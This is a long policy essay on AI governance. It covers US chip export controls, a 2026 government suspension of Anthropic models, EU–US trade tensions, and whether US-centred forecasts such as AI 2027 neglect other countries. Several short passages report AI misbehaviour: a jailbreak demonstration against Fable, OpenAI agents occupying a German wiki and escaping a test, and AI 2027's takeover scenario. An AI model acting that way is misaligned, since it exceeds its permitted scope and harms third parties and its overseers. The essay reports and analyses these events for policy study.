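Since January 2026 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, has decided case by case whether exporters may sell chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 to China. Before then, it presumed it would refuse such sales. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* says the conditions include certifying that American buyers have enough supply, sending the chips to an independent American tester, and checking who will use them, including remotely. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so the testing brings them through the United States, where the government charges a 25 percent duty. BIS still presumes it will refuse sales of the same chips to China from other countries.

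A Chinese company can't avoid the licence by buying through a foreign subsidiary. BIS confirmed on 31 May that the requirement depends on where the parent company has its headquarters, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

A further rule, in force since 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned recipients are exempt if their suppliers report every month, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so American data centres in these countries can get chips more easily than local ones.

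The November rule also applies to any data centre, wherever it is, that rents Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Export licences normally cover a shipment, but this rule also covers how the buyer later uses the chips. BIS treats a chip as subject to American rules wherever it is, and counts a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a "transfer" that needs a licence, even if the chip does not move. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the duty to get a licence falls on whoever holds the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

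Suppose a Malaysian company rents all 5,000 of its H100s in Johor to local banks. If it then offers 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, it exceeds the limit and needs a licence from the US government, even though the chips stay in Malaysia. It would also need a licence to rent the chips to a Singaporean firm training a model for the Chinese developer. Operators that already had such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

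American officials can't easily inspect a data centre in Johor, so BIS relies on the supply chain to enforce its rule. Sellers must tell buyers about the condition and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. Operators that ignore the rule risk restrictions on future exports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips age quickly, so such restrictions would seriously threaten any data centre that hopes to stay in the AI business.

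The legal basis is less secure. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but it has not become law. A court might therefore strike down part of the November rule. But suing would be risky for a foreign operator, because it would still need chips from American suppliers during the case.

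### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is the best account of what the government restricted in June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

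The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable by asking it to read some software and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws found in the demonstration were minor and already public, and that other companies' models could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government has not published evidence of anything worse.

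Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal powers Commerce relied on. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, so it is poorly suited to an order that covered Canadians and Germans.

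It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or source code, so the company has not released the technology. The government would likely point to distillation, which can transfer some of the technology by training another model on the first model's answers to huge numbers of questions. But export rules don't treat ordinary executable software as a release of its source code merely because a skilled engineer might reconstruct that code, and distillation looks similar.

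A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later, Commerce exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, but not from those on Fable 5. It withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

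The weak legal basis may not matter much in practice, since the government can also make requests, which no court can overturn. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that while the restrictions were in force, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners because the government asked it to. In return for lifting the controls, Commerce obtained promises from Anthropic to report security risks and malicious use and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Cyber Security News (2026) adds that the department reserved the right to bring the controls back.

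### How governments and banks responded

The European Commission warned that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). In Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026), Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen called Europe an economic opportunity, "not a security risk", and urged it to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. European leaders then asked for access at the G7 summit.

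The order came days after the Indian outsourcing company TCS announced a partnership with Anthropic that included 50,000 licences for its staff. Das and Aryan (2026) reported in *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* that an Indian official promised to raise the matter through diplomatic channels, but said the long-term damage would be to the company's revenues. The Indian government also began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*.

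Neehar Pathare, who runs an Indian cybersecurity company, told Das and Aryan that banks and payment firms had been designing automatic security tests around the models. Without the models, he said, fixing a flaw could again take weeks instead of hours. Others in the industry were less worried about Fable, and Pathare has reasons to stress the danger because his company sells security services.

Most European banks lost nothing on 12 June because they had never had access to Mythos. In April the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, wanted European governments to ask for it (Canepa, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*). In May the European Central Bank urged American banks with access to tell European rivals what they had learned (The Irish Times, *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws*, 2026). Anthropic itself had chosen to limit that earlier version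 to a few organisations, mostly American. The central bank's July order to close AI-related security gaps by 31 October (Pape, *ECB tells banks*, 2026) continued this earlier work and should not count as a response to the export controls.

Commerce said it lifted the restriction because of Anthropic's promises and a new assessment of the risk. No public evidence suggests that any foreign protest shortened the restriction.

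### Tariff threats and European rules

American officials have mostly aimed their trade threats at the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms, rather than at the AI Act. The main public threats of 2025 were these:

| American action | What the EU did afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| February: Trump orders officials to consider tariffs over foreign taxes and rules on American technology companies | In April, fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, some weeks later than expected |
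| 25 August: Trump threatens tariffs and chip restrictions on countries with such rules | Held back a fine on Google for a few days, then fined it €2.95 billion on 5 September |
| 5 September: Trump threatens a trade investigation over the Google fine | Kept the fine, and in November proposed delaying parts of the AI Act |
| 24 November: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick links lower steel tariffs to changes in digital rules | Fined X €120 million on 5 December |
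| 16 December: the US trade representative threatens European service companies, naming Mistral, SAP and Spotify | Opened proceedings over Grok in January 2026 |
| 23 December: the State Department bars former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners from the country | Fined Google €890 million in July 2026 |

The September delay is the most plausible example of American pressure having an effect. The press reported that the EU's trade commissioner had objected to the timing while Brussels waited for lower American tariffs on cars. But the EU fined Google within days, so the threat helped Google very little.

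The delay to the AI Act was much more important, but the evidence that the United States caused it is weaker. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had publicly asked for a two-year pause. The EU also kept the duties on general-purpose models and the date it could start enforcing them. These parts of the Act fall most heavily on American frontier developers, and if the EU had mainly been trying to please Washington, it would have delayed them first.

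The EU made a written concession to the United States in a joint trade statement of August 2025, confirming that it would not charge online services for using telecoms networks. American companies had opposed such charges for years. Canada is an even clearer case of yielding to American pressure. Trump broke off trade talks over its digital services tax on 27 June 2025, and Canada dropped the tax two days later so that the talks could resume. Neither concession concerned the safety of AI models.

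Threats can also deter a government from proposing a rule, and this leaves hardly any public trace. An EU official admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms, which suggests that such caution exists.

### What other states could withhold

| Leverage | Who controls it in law | Has anyone used it over AI? | What using it would cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
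| Chip-making machines | The Dutch and Japanese governments, through export licences | Yes, against China and alongside American controls | Lost sales and probable American retaliation |
| Production of advanced chips | Taiwan's government, though American rules also apply | Yes, against Chinese companies | TSMC's main customers, and perhaps American military support |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea's government, though American rules also apply | Not on Korea's own initiative | The best customers of Samsung and SK hynix |
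| Gallium and rare earths | China's commerce ministry | Yes, against the United States and others | Lost trade, and new mines elsewhere |
| Access to a large market | The EU and national governments | Yes, mostly over privacy and content | Their own users lose the product |

The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, and Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chip-making equipment in July 2023. Both countries were working with the United States. Using export controls against American AI developers would be much harder, because TSMC makes most of their chips in Taiwan. The Dutch would have to block sales to Taiwan, and the machines already there would keep running until they needed parts or servicing. ASML also depends on American components, so the United States could retaliate against it.

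American export controls cover many foreign products. Under rules of December 2024, a chip-making machine built entirely abroad can fall under them if it contains a single American chip, and BIS presumes that every such machine does. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the rules apply to virtually every chip-making machine in the world, although BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan from much of them because they have similar controls. The November 2026 rule also requires foreign factories to get a licence before supplying certain advanced chips to a designer that lacks American approval, so the United States already has a say in whom TSMC makes chips for. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot qualify for one of the two kinds of approval.

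Taiwan has its own export law and in 2025 used it to restrict sales to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. That September it announced controls on chips for South Africa in a dispute over its office there, then suspended them within days. Taiwan would have far more to lose by using such controls against the United States, because North American customers provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue and Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States.

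South Korea's position is similar. American developers can't replace Korean memory quickly, but a Korean embargo would help the American producer, Micron. Samsung and SK hynix also run factories in China, and Introl reports that they now depend on annual American licences to supply those factories with equipment.

Only China has used this kind of leverage against the United States and won a visible concession. On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. On 9 October, China announced rare-earth controls that would have let it approve or refuse, case by case, supplies for making the most advanced chips. Both sides suspended their measures after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). The notice in the Federal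 Register (2025) suspended the American rule until 9 November 2026.

The two suspensions came out of one negotiation, so a causal link is much more plausible than in the European cases. China got relief for its companies, but nothing changed in how American developers train or test models. China's controls also alarmed Japan and Europe, which are now paying for mines and refineries elsewhere. The threat will lose some of its force if China keeps repeating it.

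Large markets also have leverage because they can restrict foreign companies' access. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, lets it restrict foreign services, investment and access to public contracts if another country uses economic pressure to change its policies. Using the law requires the support of a qualified majority of member states, and the EU has never done so. European companies could replace some American services with Chinese open-weight models, which makes a ban on those services less disruptive, except for work that needs the best model.

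### Proposals to act together

In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together, including on AI. Britain has promised to work with other middle powers on testing and security. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* collects more specific proposals that European researchers made after the June restriction. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", with joint spending on models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Mythos. He would have Europe secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

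The campaign group ControlAI has instead proposed that middle powers agree to prevent the development of superintelligence, monitor one another's research, and use trade restrictions to get other countries to join.

The backers of these plans don't form one coalition because their goals conflict. Röttger wants Europe to get the strongest American models, while ControlAI wants to stop companies from building much stronger ones. A government can't easily threaten a developer both for withholding its best model and for developing the next one. Countries in the supply chain have other interests. South Korea earns more when developers train bigger models, the UAE wants to host the models, and India wants them to be cheap.

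Tran offers another reason for governments not to join a bloc against the United States or China, which is that they would lose some of their freedom to deal with both. Nobody knows which country's technology or rules will win, so a middle power can gain by delaying commitments and keeping access to both American and Chinese systems. It may also be useful as a mediator, since the United States and China can't check each other's claims about AI.

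A simple example shows the attraction of a coalition. A developer has annual revenue of $40 billion, and each of ten states provides 5 percent of it, or $2 billion. The states want independent testers to examine every model before release. The delays and extra work would cost the developer 8 percent of its revenue, or $3.2 billion.

| | One state acts alone | Ten states act together |
| --- | --- | --- |
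| Cost of refusing the tests | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Cost of accepting them | $3.2 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Cheaper choice | Leave the market | Accept the tests |

A single state fails even if the developer is certain that it will carry out its threat. The ten together can succeed even if the developer has serious doubts. If it thinks there is a probability *p* that they will all close their markets, accepting the tests is cheaper when

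*p* × $20 billion > $3.2 billion,

so *p* only has to exceed 16 percent.

On the same numbers, such a coalition might not last. Two states together provide $4 billion, which is enough to make refusal more expensive than the tests. Each of the other eight could therefore leave, keep its access whatever happened, and still get a tested model. But if nine states leave for this reason, the remaining one cannot make refusal more expensive than the tests on its own.

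A more ambitious demand requires more states to stay in the coalition. Suppose the states want the developer to hold back its strongest model, which would cost it $12 billion. Six states provide exactly that much, so at least seven must stay. The American government could break the coalition by winning over four of the ten, perhaps with chip licences or lower tariffs.

The example overstates the coalition's leverage because lost revenue is not the same as lost profit. A developer short of chips could use the freed computing power to serve customers elsewhere. If it recovered half its lost sales, the joint threat would be worth $10 billion, which is still enough to get the tests but not enough to make the developer hold back the model.

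It also assumes that the developer is free to accept. In September the White House requested that new models be kept from British testers. If it made that request an order, the ten states would have to persuade the government as well as the company. A developer about to lose half its revenue would lobby on their side, but the lobbying might fail, since in June the Commerce Department was willing to let Anthropic lose all its sales of Fable 5 for 18 days.

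## Do US-centred accounts miss these actors?

The June restriction is easy to explain with just two actors, the American government and an American company. Several well-known accounts of AI's future explain most of what matters in the same way. Critics who say these accounts miss the rest of the world can mean that an account leaves an actor out, gives it too little weight, or makes a wrong prediction because of how it treats the actor. Anyone can check for an omission by reading the text. The right weight depends on what the account is meant to explain. For example, a forecast of when AI will surpass humans needs less detail about Nigeria than a forecast of who will lose their jobs. A wrong prediction is the most serious complaint, because it gives even people who care only about the frontier a reason to look beyond the United States.

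### What the accounts contain

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own research and builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every kind of thinking. OpenBrain's main rival is a Chinese company, and only the executive branch of the US government can realistically stop OpenBrain.

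Other countries are mostly spectators in the story. OpenBrain has agreed to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so the British know nothing about the models it uses internally. The EU is also behind, because OpenBrain hasn't released its best models there. When news of a dangerous model leaks, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. In one of the two endings, the Middle East, Africa and South America watch uneasily and recognise their "growing irrelevance in global affairs".

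Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the Gulf a larger part in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Its chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* describes Middle Eastern rulers who offer electricity and giant data centres in return for a say in advanced AI. Aschenbrenner wants the biggest clusters in the United States or close democratic allies, because a foreign host could steal a model's weights or seize the building, and the ability to do so would itself give the host influence. He compares making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and hosting the data centres abroad to storing finished nuclear weapons there.

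He also argues that the United States doesn't need the Gulf's energy. By his estimate, the gas for a 100-gigawatt cluster would take about 1,200 new wells. A rig drills about three wells a month, so the 40 rigs then working in the shale field around Pennsylvania would need

1,200 ÷ (40 × 3) = 10 months.

Building enough generators would be harder, and he thinks that permits and climate commitments are the real obstacles.

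In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner calls an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign would also see that a lead of a few months might decide who dominates the world, so it would be tempted to cheat. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to get well ahead and then enforce safety norms on everyone else, as happened with nuclear weapons.

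Policy papers from Washington discuss foreign countries mainly as competitors for data centres. The Carnegie Endowment warned in June 2026 that local opposition, permits and the electricity grid threaten the American lead in computing, while China and the Gulf are trying to catch up or attract developers. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* makes a similar case. The Carnegie paper also mentions Europe, as an ally that may be left behind. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic cluster in Indiana.

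The complaint that US-centred accounts omit these actors mostly fails, at least for Britain, the EU and the Gulf. The complaint that they give these actors too little weight is stronger, and AI 2027 gives it some support. The scenario's two endings depend on a committee of ten voting on whether to keep using a suspect model. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and AI later kills nearly everyone. In the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, partly because of public pressure. Two members changing their votes would switch the ending, so a European threat to close its market or a warning from British testers could plausibly have decided the matter. AI 2027 may not endorse that conclusion, but such a close vote is a poor reason to dismiss outside pressure.

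### The case for watching Washington and the labs

US-centred accounts have a good record on where computing power is. AI 2027 gives American companies 70 percent of the world's AI compute in August 2027 and China 10 percent. Epoch AI's estimate by location, 72 percent in the United States and about 10 percent in China, suggests the scenario had the proportions about right.

The scenario also came close on British testing. In it, Britain can no longer see the best models by May 2027. Britain did lose access to some new models for several weeks from September 2026. The cause differed from the scenario's, but the episode showed that Britain did depend on others for access.

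Foreign governments also move more slowly than the companies. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes politics as slow. In four years, AI models went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The EU took five years to go from proposing the AI Act to having the power to enforce it against the developers of such models.

By contrast, on 30 November 2026 two companies announced plans about the pace of development without needing any foreign government's consent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.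 As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger AI.

The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to cooperate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

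There is no sign that a foreign government caused either announcement. The announcements are good evidence about who decides, but weaker evidence that the decisions slow anything down. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay. The effect is probably this small in part because smaller-scale research continues. A foreign government that forced the same delay on one company would presumably achieve just as little.

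### Leicht's advice to everyone else

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that middle powers such as Canada and Germany can't constrain how American and Chinese companies develop frontier models. He says people who care about AI safety should stop asking these governments to try.

Leicht accepts that the EU's duties are formally conditions for selling in Europe, but he thinks they regulate development in practice if a company has to change how it develops a model to meet them. He expects developers to put up with such rules while they are easy to meet. Once the rules become a burden, he expects developers to ask the American government for help, and Europe to back down because it fears retaliation.

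He also believes that this kind of regulation worked best when few people were paying attention. The EU's data protection law became routine before serious opposition formed. Heads of government now follow AI closely, and the US government watches for foreign rules on American companies, so new attempts meet resistance sooner. They can even backfire, because American opponents of safety rules can dismiss such rules as a European import.

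Leicht wants middle powers to govern deployment instead. They could strengthen their defences against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, and prepare for job losses. The United States can tax AI companies and share out the money, but a country whose workers lose their jobs to a foreign model may have nothing comparable to tax. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) add that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI in their governments and economies.

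Most governments already behave roughly as Leicht recommends. Schwab and colleagues, who set out to test his argument, found that four in five bodies in their sample that govern general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology. These bodies mostly supervise banks, platforms and other users of AI.

But Schwab and colleagues also identify the main weakness of this approach. A model gets its dangerous capabilities in training and they carry over to every product built on it, but a regulator who looks at a single product may not see them. The incidents of 2026 showed that a model can also cause harm in a country where nobody has deployed it. The owners of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents occupied had not chosen to use those agents. Better defences, which Leicht favours, would have helped the owners but would not have made the next escape from a test less likely.

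Leicht makes two exceptions. He says countries in the chip supply chain have leverage over AI development, although using it would be economically suicidal. And in an interview with Tom Reed, he proposes that allied democracies build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the biggest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters in 2026. A group of countries with its own frontier models would affect frontier development. So Leicht is claiming only that middle powers can't control the frontier by regulating it from outside, and he leaves open whether they could join it.

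*The Awareness Gap* treats the rest of the world as important. It compares it to the provinces of the Roman Empire, whose recruits and goods kept Rome safe, though Rome's leaders didn't appreciate this until too late.

### Having influence and deserving it

Tran gives the best theoretical reason to expect more influence from outsiders. Nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, even with access to its weights, so governments must rely on tests, audits and certificates. Drug regulators similarly used clinical trials to approve medicines without knowing exactly how the medicines worked. This reliance gives power to whoever runs the tests that others trust, and so to a technically capable state that can mediate between the United States and China. Tran suggests South Korea, Singapore and India.

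If OpenAI's proposed limits ever covered Chinese developers, a third state would be needed to check compliance, since neither the US nor China would accept the other's measurements. That state would need access to the models, and Britain's experience in September shows that Washington can interfere with such access. No state is publicly known to have verified a frontier model for both powers. The international network of testing institutes could be a starting point, though Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that it was not designed for political action.

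Some evidence also suggests that governments learn from one another independently of the United States. J.P. Singh of George Mason University and his team used software to compare the topics in more than 70 national AI strategies, as he describes in Project Syndicate's *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (2026). EU countries cluster together, as do Latin American ones, and Spain belongs to both groups. The United States and China do not cluster with each other or with any other country. This undermines the idea that other countries merely follow one of the two powers. However, governments may write about the same topics because they have the same problems, and similarities between national strategies do not in themselves affect developers in California.

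*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the world much as US-centred accounts do, although it is often cited against them. It uses "Global Majority" to mean marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. Okolo and Raji write that a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, set standards that these countries have to accept. Only 37 percent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67 percent worldwide.

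Okolo and Raji reject the idea that this is acceptable. They see some hope in national and regional strategies, which about 13 African countries had published or drafted by July 2025. The African Union's strategy covers risks that an American safety framework would probably leave out, such as electronic waste, pressure on water supplies and the loss of local knowledge.

Anthonio Oladimeji, who leads AI safety work in Nigeria, makes a similar complaint about the people who study AI risk. Oladimeji's essay *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People* calls Africa's absence one of the most neglected problems in the field. Oladimeji writes that people usually pause politely when they hear about the work in Nigeria, as if they doubted that it counted as AI safety.

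These are arguments that Africa ought to have influence, and their premise is that it has very little now. They therefore can't show that AI 2027 is wrong to make Africa a spectator. A forecast can accurately describe an unfair situation without justifying it, and people who would suffer from a failure have a claim to be consulted even if they couldn't prevent it.

Leaving Africans out can still lead to factual mistakes. For example, researchers who test safeguards mainly in English will underestimate how often those safeguards fail. Leicht's advice also suits Germany better than Nigeria, because a government needs money and working institutions to build the defences he recommends.

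### Four events as a test

None of the accounts above predicts events using only the interests and powers of the American government and American labs, but imagining one that did shows what the other actors add.

Such an account would have predicted that the European Commission would send OpenAI and Anthropic some questions and do nothing more, given the tariff threats and Europe's need for American models. The Commission's reported plan to open formal proceedings against both companies is only mild evidence against this, because the Commission has not confirmed the plan and opening a case does the companies little harm. Leicht's more careful prediction, that enforcement will collapse once it hurts, is still untested. It would be disproved if the Commission made either company change how it secures its tests and then kept the order in place despite American retaliation. AI 2027 points to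 a different obstacle. In it, OpenBrain avoids British testing through its definition of "deployment", and OpenAI may avoid the EU's duties through the AI Act's exemption for models still in testing.

The founding of WAICO would have surprised a forecaster who relied on a US-centred account. A forecaster who considered both the United States and China would have done better, but would probably have expected countries to split into two blocs. Kenya instead joined WAICO while staying in the testing network that Britain co-ordinates. A forecaster interested only in the models lost nothing by ignoring WAICO, since it has not affected any frontier developer.

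AI 2027 makes a more serious mistake about China's companies. In its scenario, China begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and moves most new chips to a single guarded site. In reality, Chinese developers were still competing with one another that autumn and publishing weights, a practice that had already helped persuade OpenAI to release open weights of its own.

The Washington-only account gets the terms of the Gulf data centre deals right, because the American government decides who receives the chips. But it doesn't explain that developers wanted to build there for the money and electricity. Aschenbrenner understood the attraction and warned against it, but Washington approved the deals anyway. The blogger Philipp Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, scored the essay's forecasts and found them more accurate on computing and energy than on politics, partly because the United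 States made commercial deals and loosened export controls where Aschenbrenner had expected a security response. Aschenbrenner was wrong about the country he had studied most closely. He also worried mainly about what Gulf rulers might do to the data centres, but the first serious damage came from Iran.

The June restriction is the strongest case for the Washington-only account, since foreign protests had no visible effect on it. The account is less useful for predicting how customers will respond. India, for example, responded by planning its own AI infrastructure. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that American allies should demand the same commercial terms as American companies, and be willing to turn to China if they don't get sufficient access. Chinese open-weight models make that threat more believable. If enough customers left, the next such restriction would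 cost American companies more, and Washington might hesitate to impose it.

### What each actor has changed

The table gives the best public evidence for each actor at the four levels. An entry means the actor contributed to the change but may not have been its only cause. "None known" does not rule out influence in private.

| Actor | Existence | Commitment | Conduct | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
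| EU | AI Act and Code of Practice | Six large developers signed the whole Code | Developers answered formal questions, and OpenAI filed an incident report | None known |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Tests models, often before release | Developers agreed to give it access | OpenAI fixed weaknesses in its safeguards that the institute had found | None known |
| Britain and South Korea as summit hosts | Seoul commitments | Twenty companies signed | Six companies published safety frameworks just as the deadline arrived | None known |
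| Privacy and content regulators, such as those of Italy and South Korea | Existing national laws | X described new safeguards to Malaysia and Indonesia | ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok changed as services | None known |
| United Nations | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Microsoft promised to apply UNESCO's ethics recommendation | None known | Anthropic chose to base some of Claude's training principles on the 1948 human rights declaration |
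| China's government | WAICO and domestic AI rules | None known through WAICO | Chinese companies test and register their chatbots | Chinese companies train models to refuse banned subjects |
| Chinese developers, as competitors | Free open-weight models | None known | OpenAI released open-weight models, partly in response | None known |
| Gulf states | Investment funds and data-centre sites | OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate Stargate UAE | Anthropic dropped its refusal of Gulf money | None known |
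| India | Guidelines and a planned law | Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi commitments | OpenAI designed a cheaper subscription for Indian customers, without an official request | None known |
| Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan | Export licences for machines and chips | None known | Suppliers withhold some machines and chips from Chinese companies | Probably limits what Chinese developers can train, together with American controls |
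| African Union and ASEAN | Non-binding strategy and guides | None known | None known | None known |
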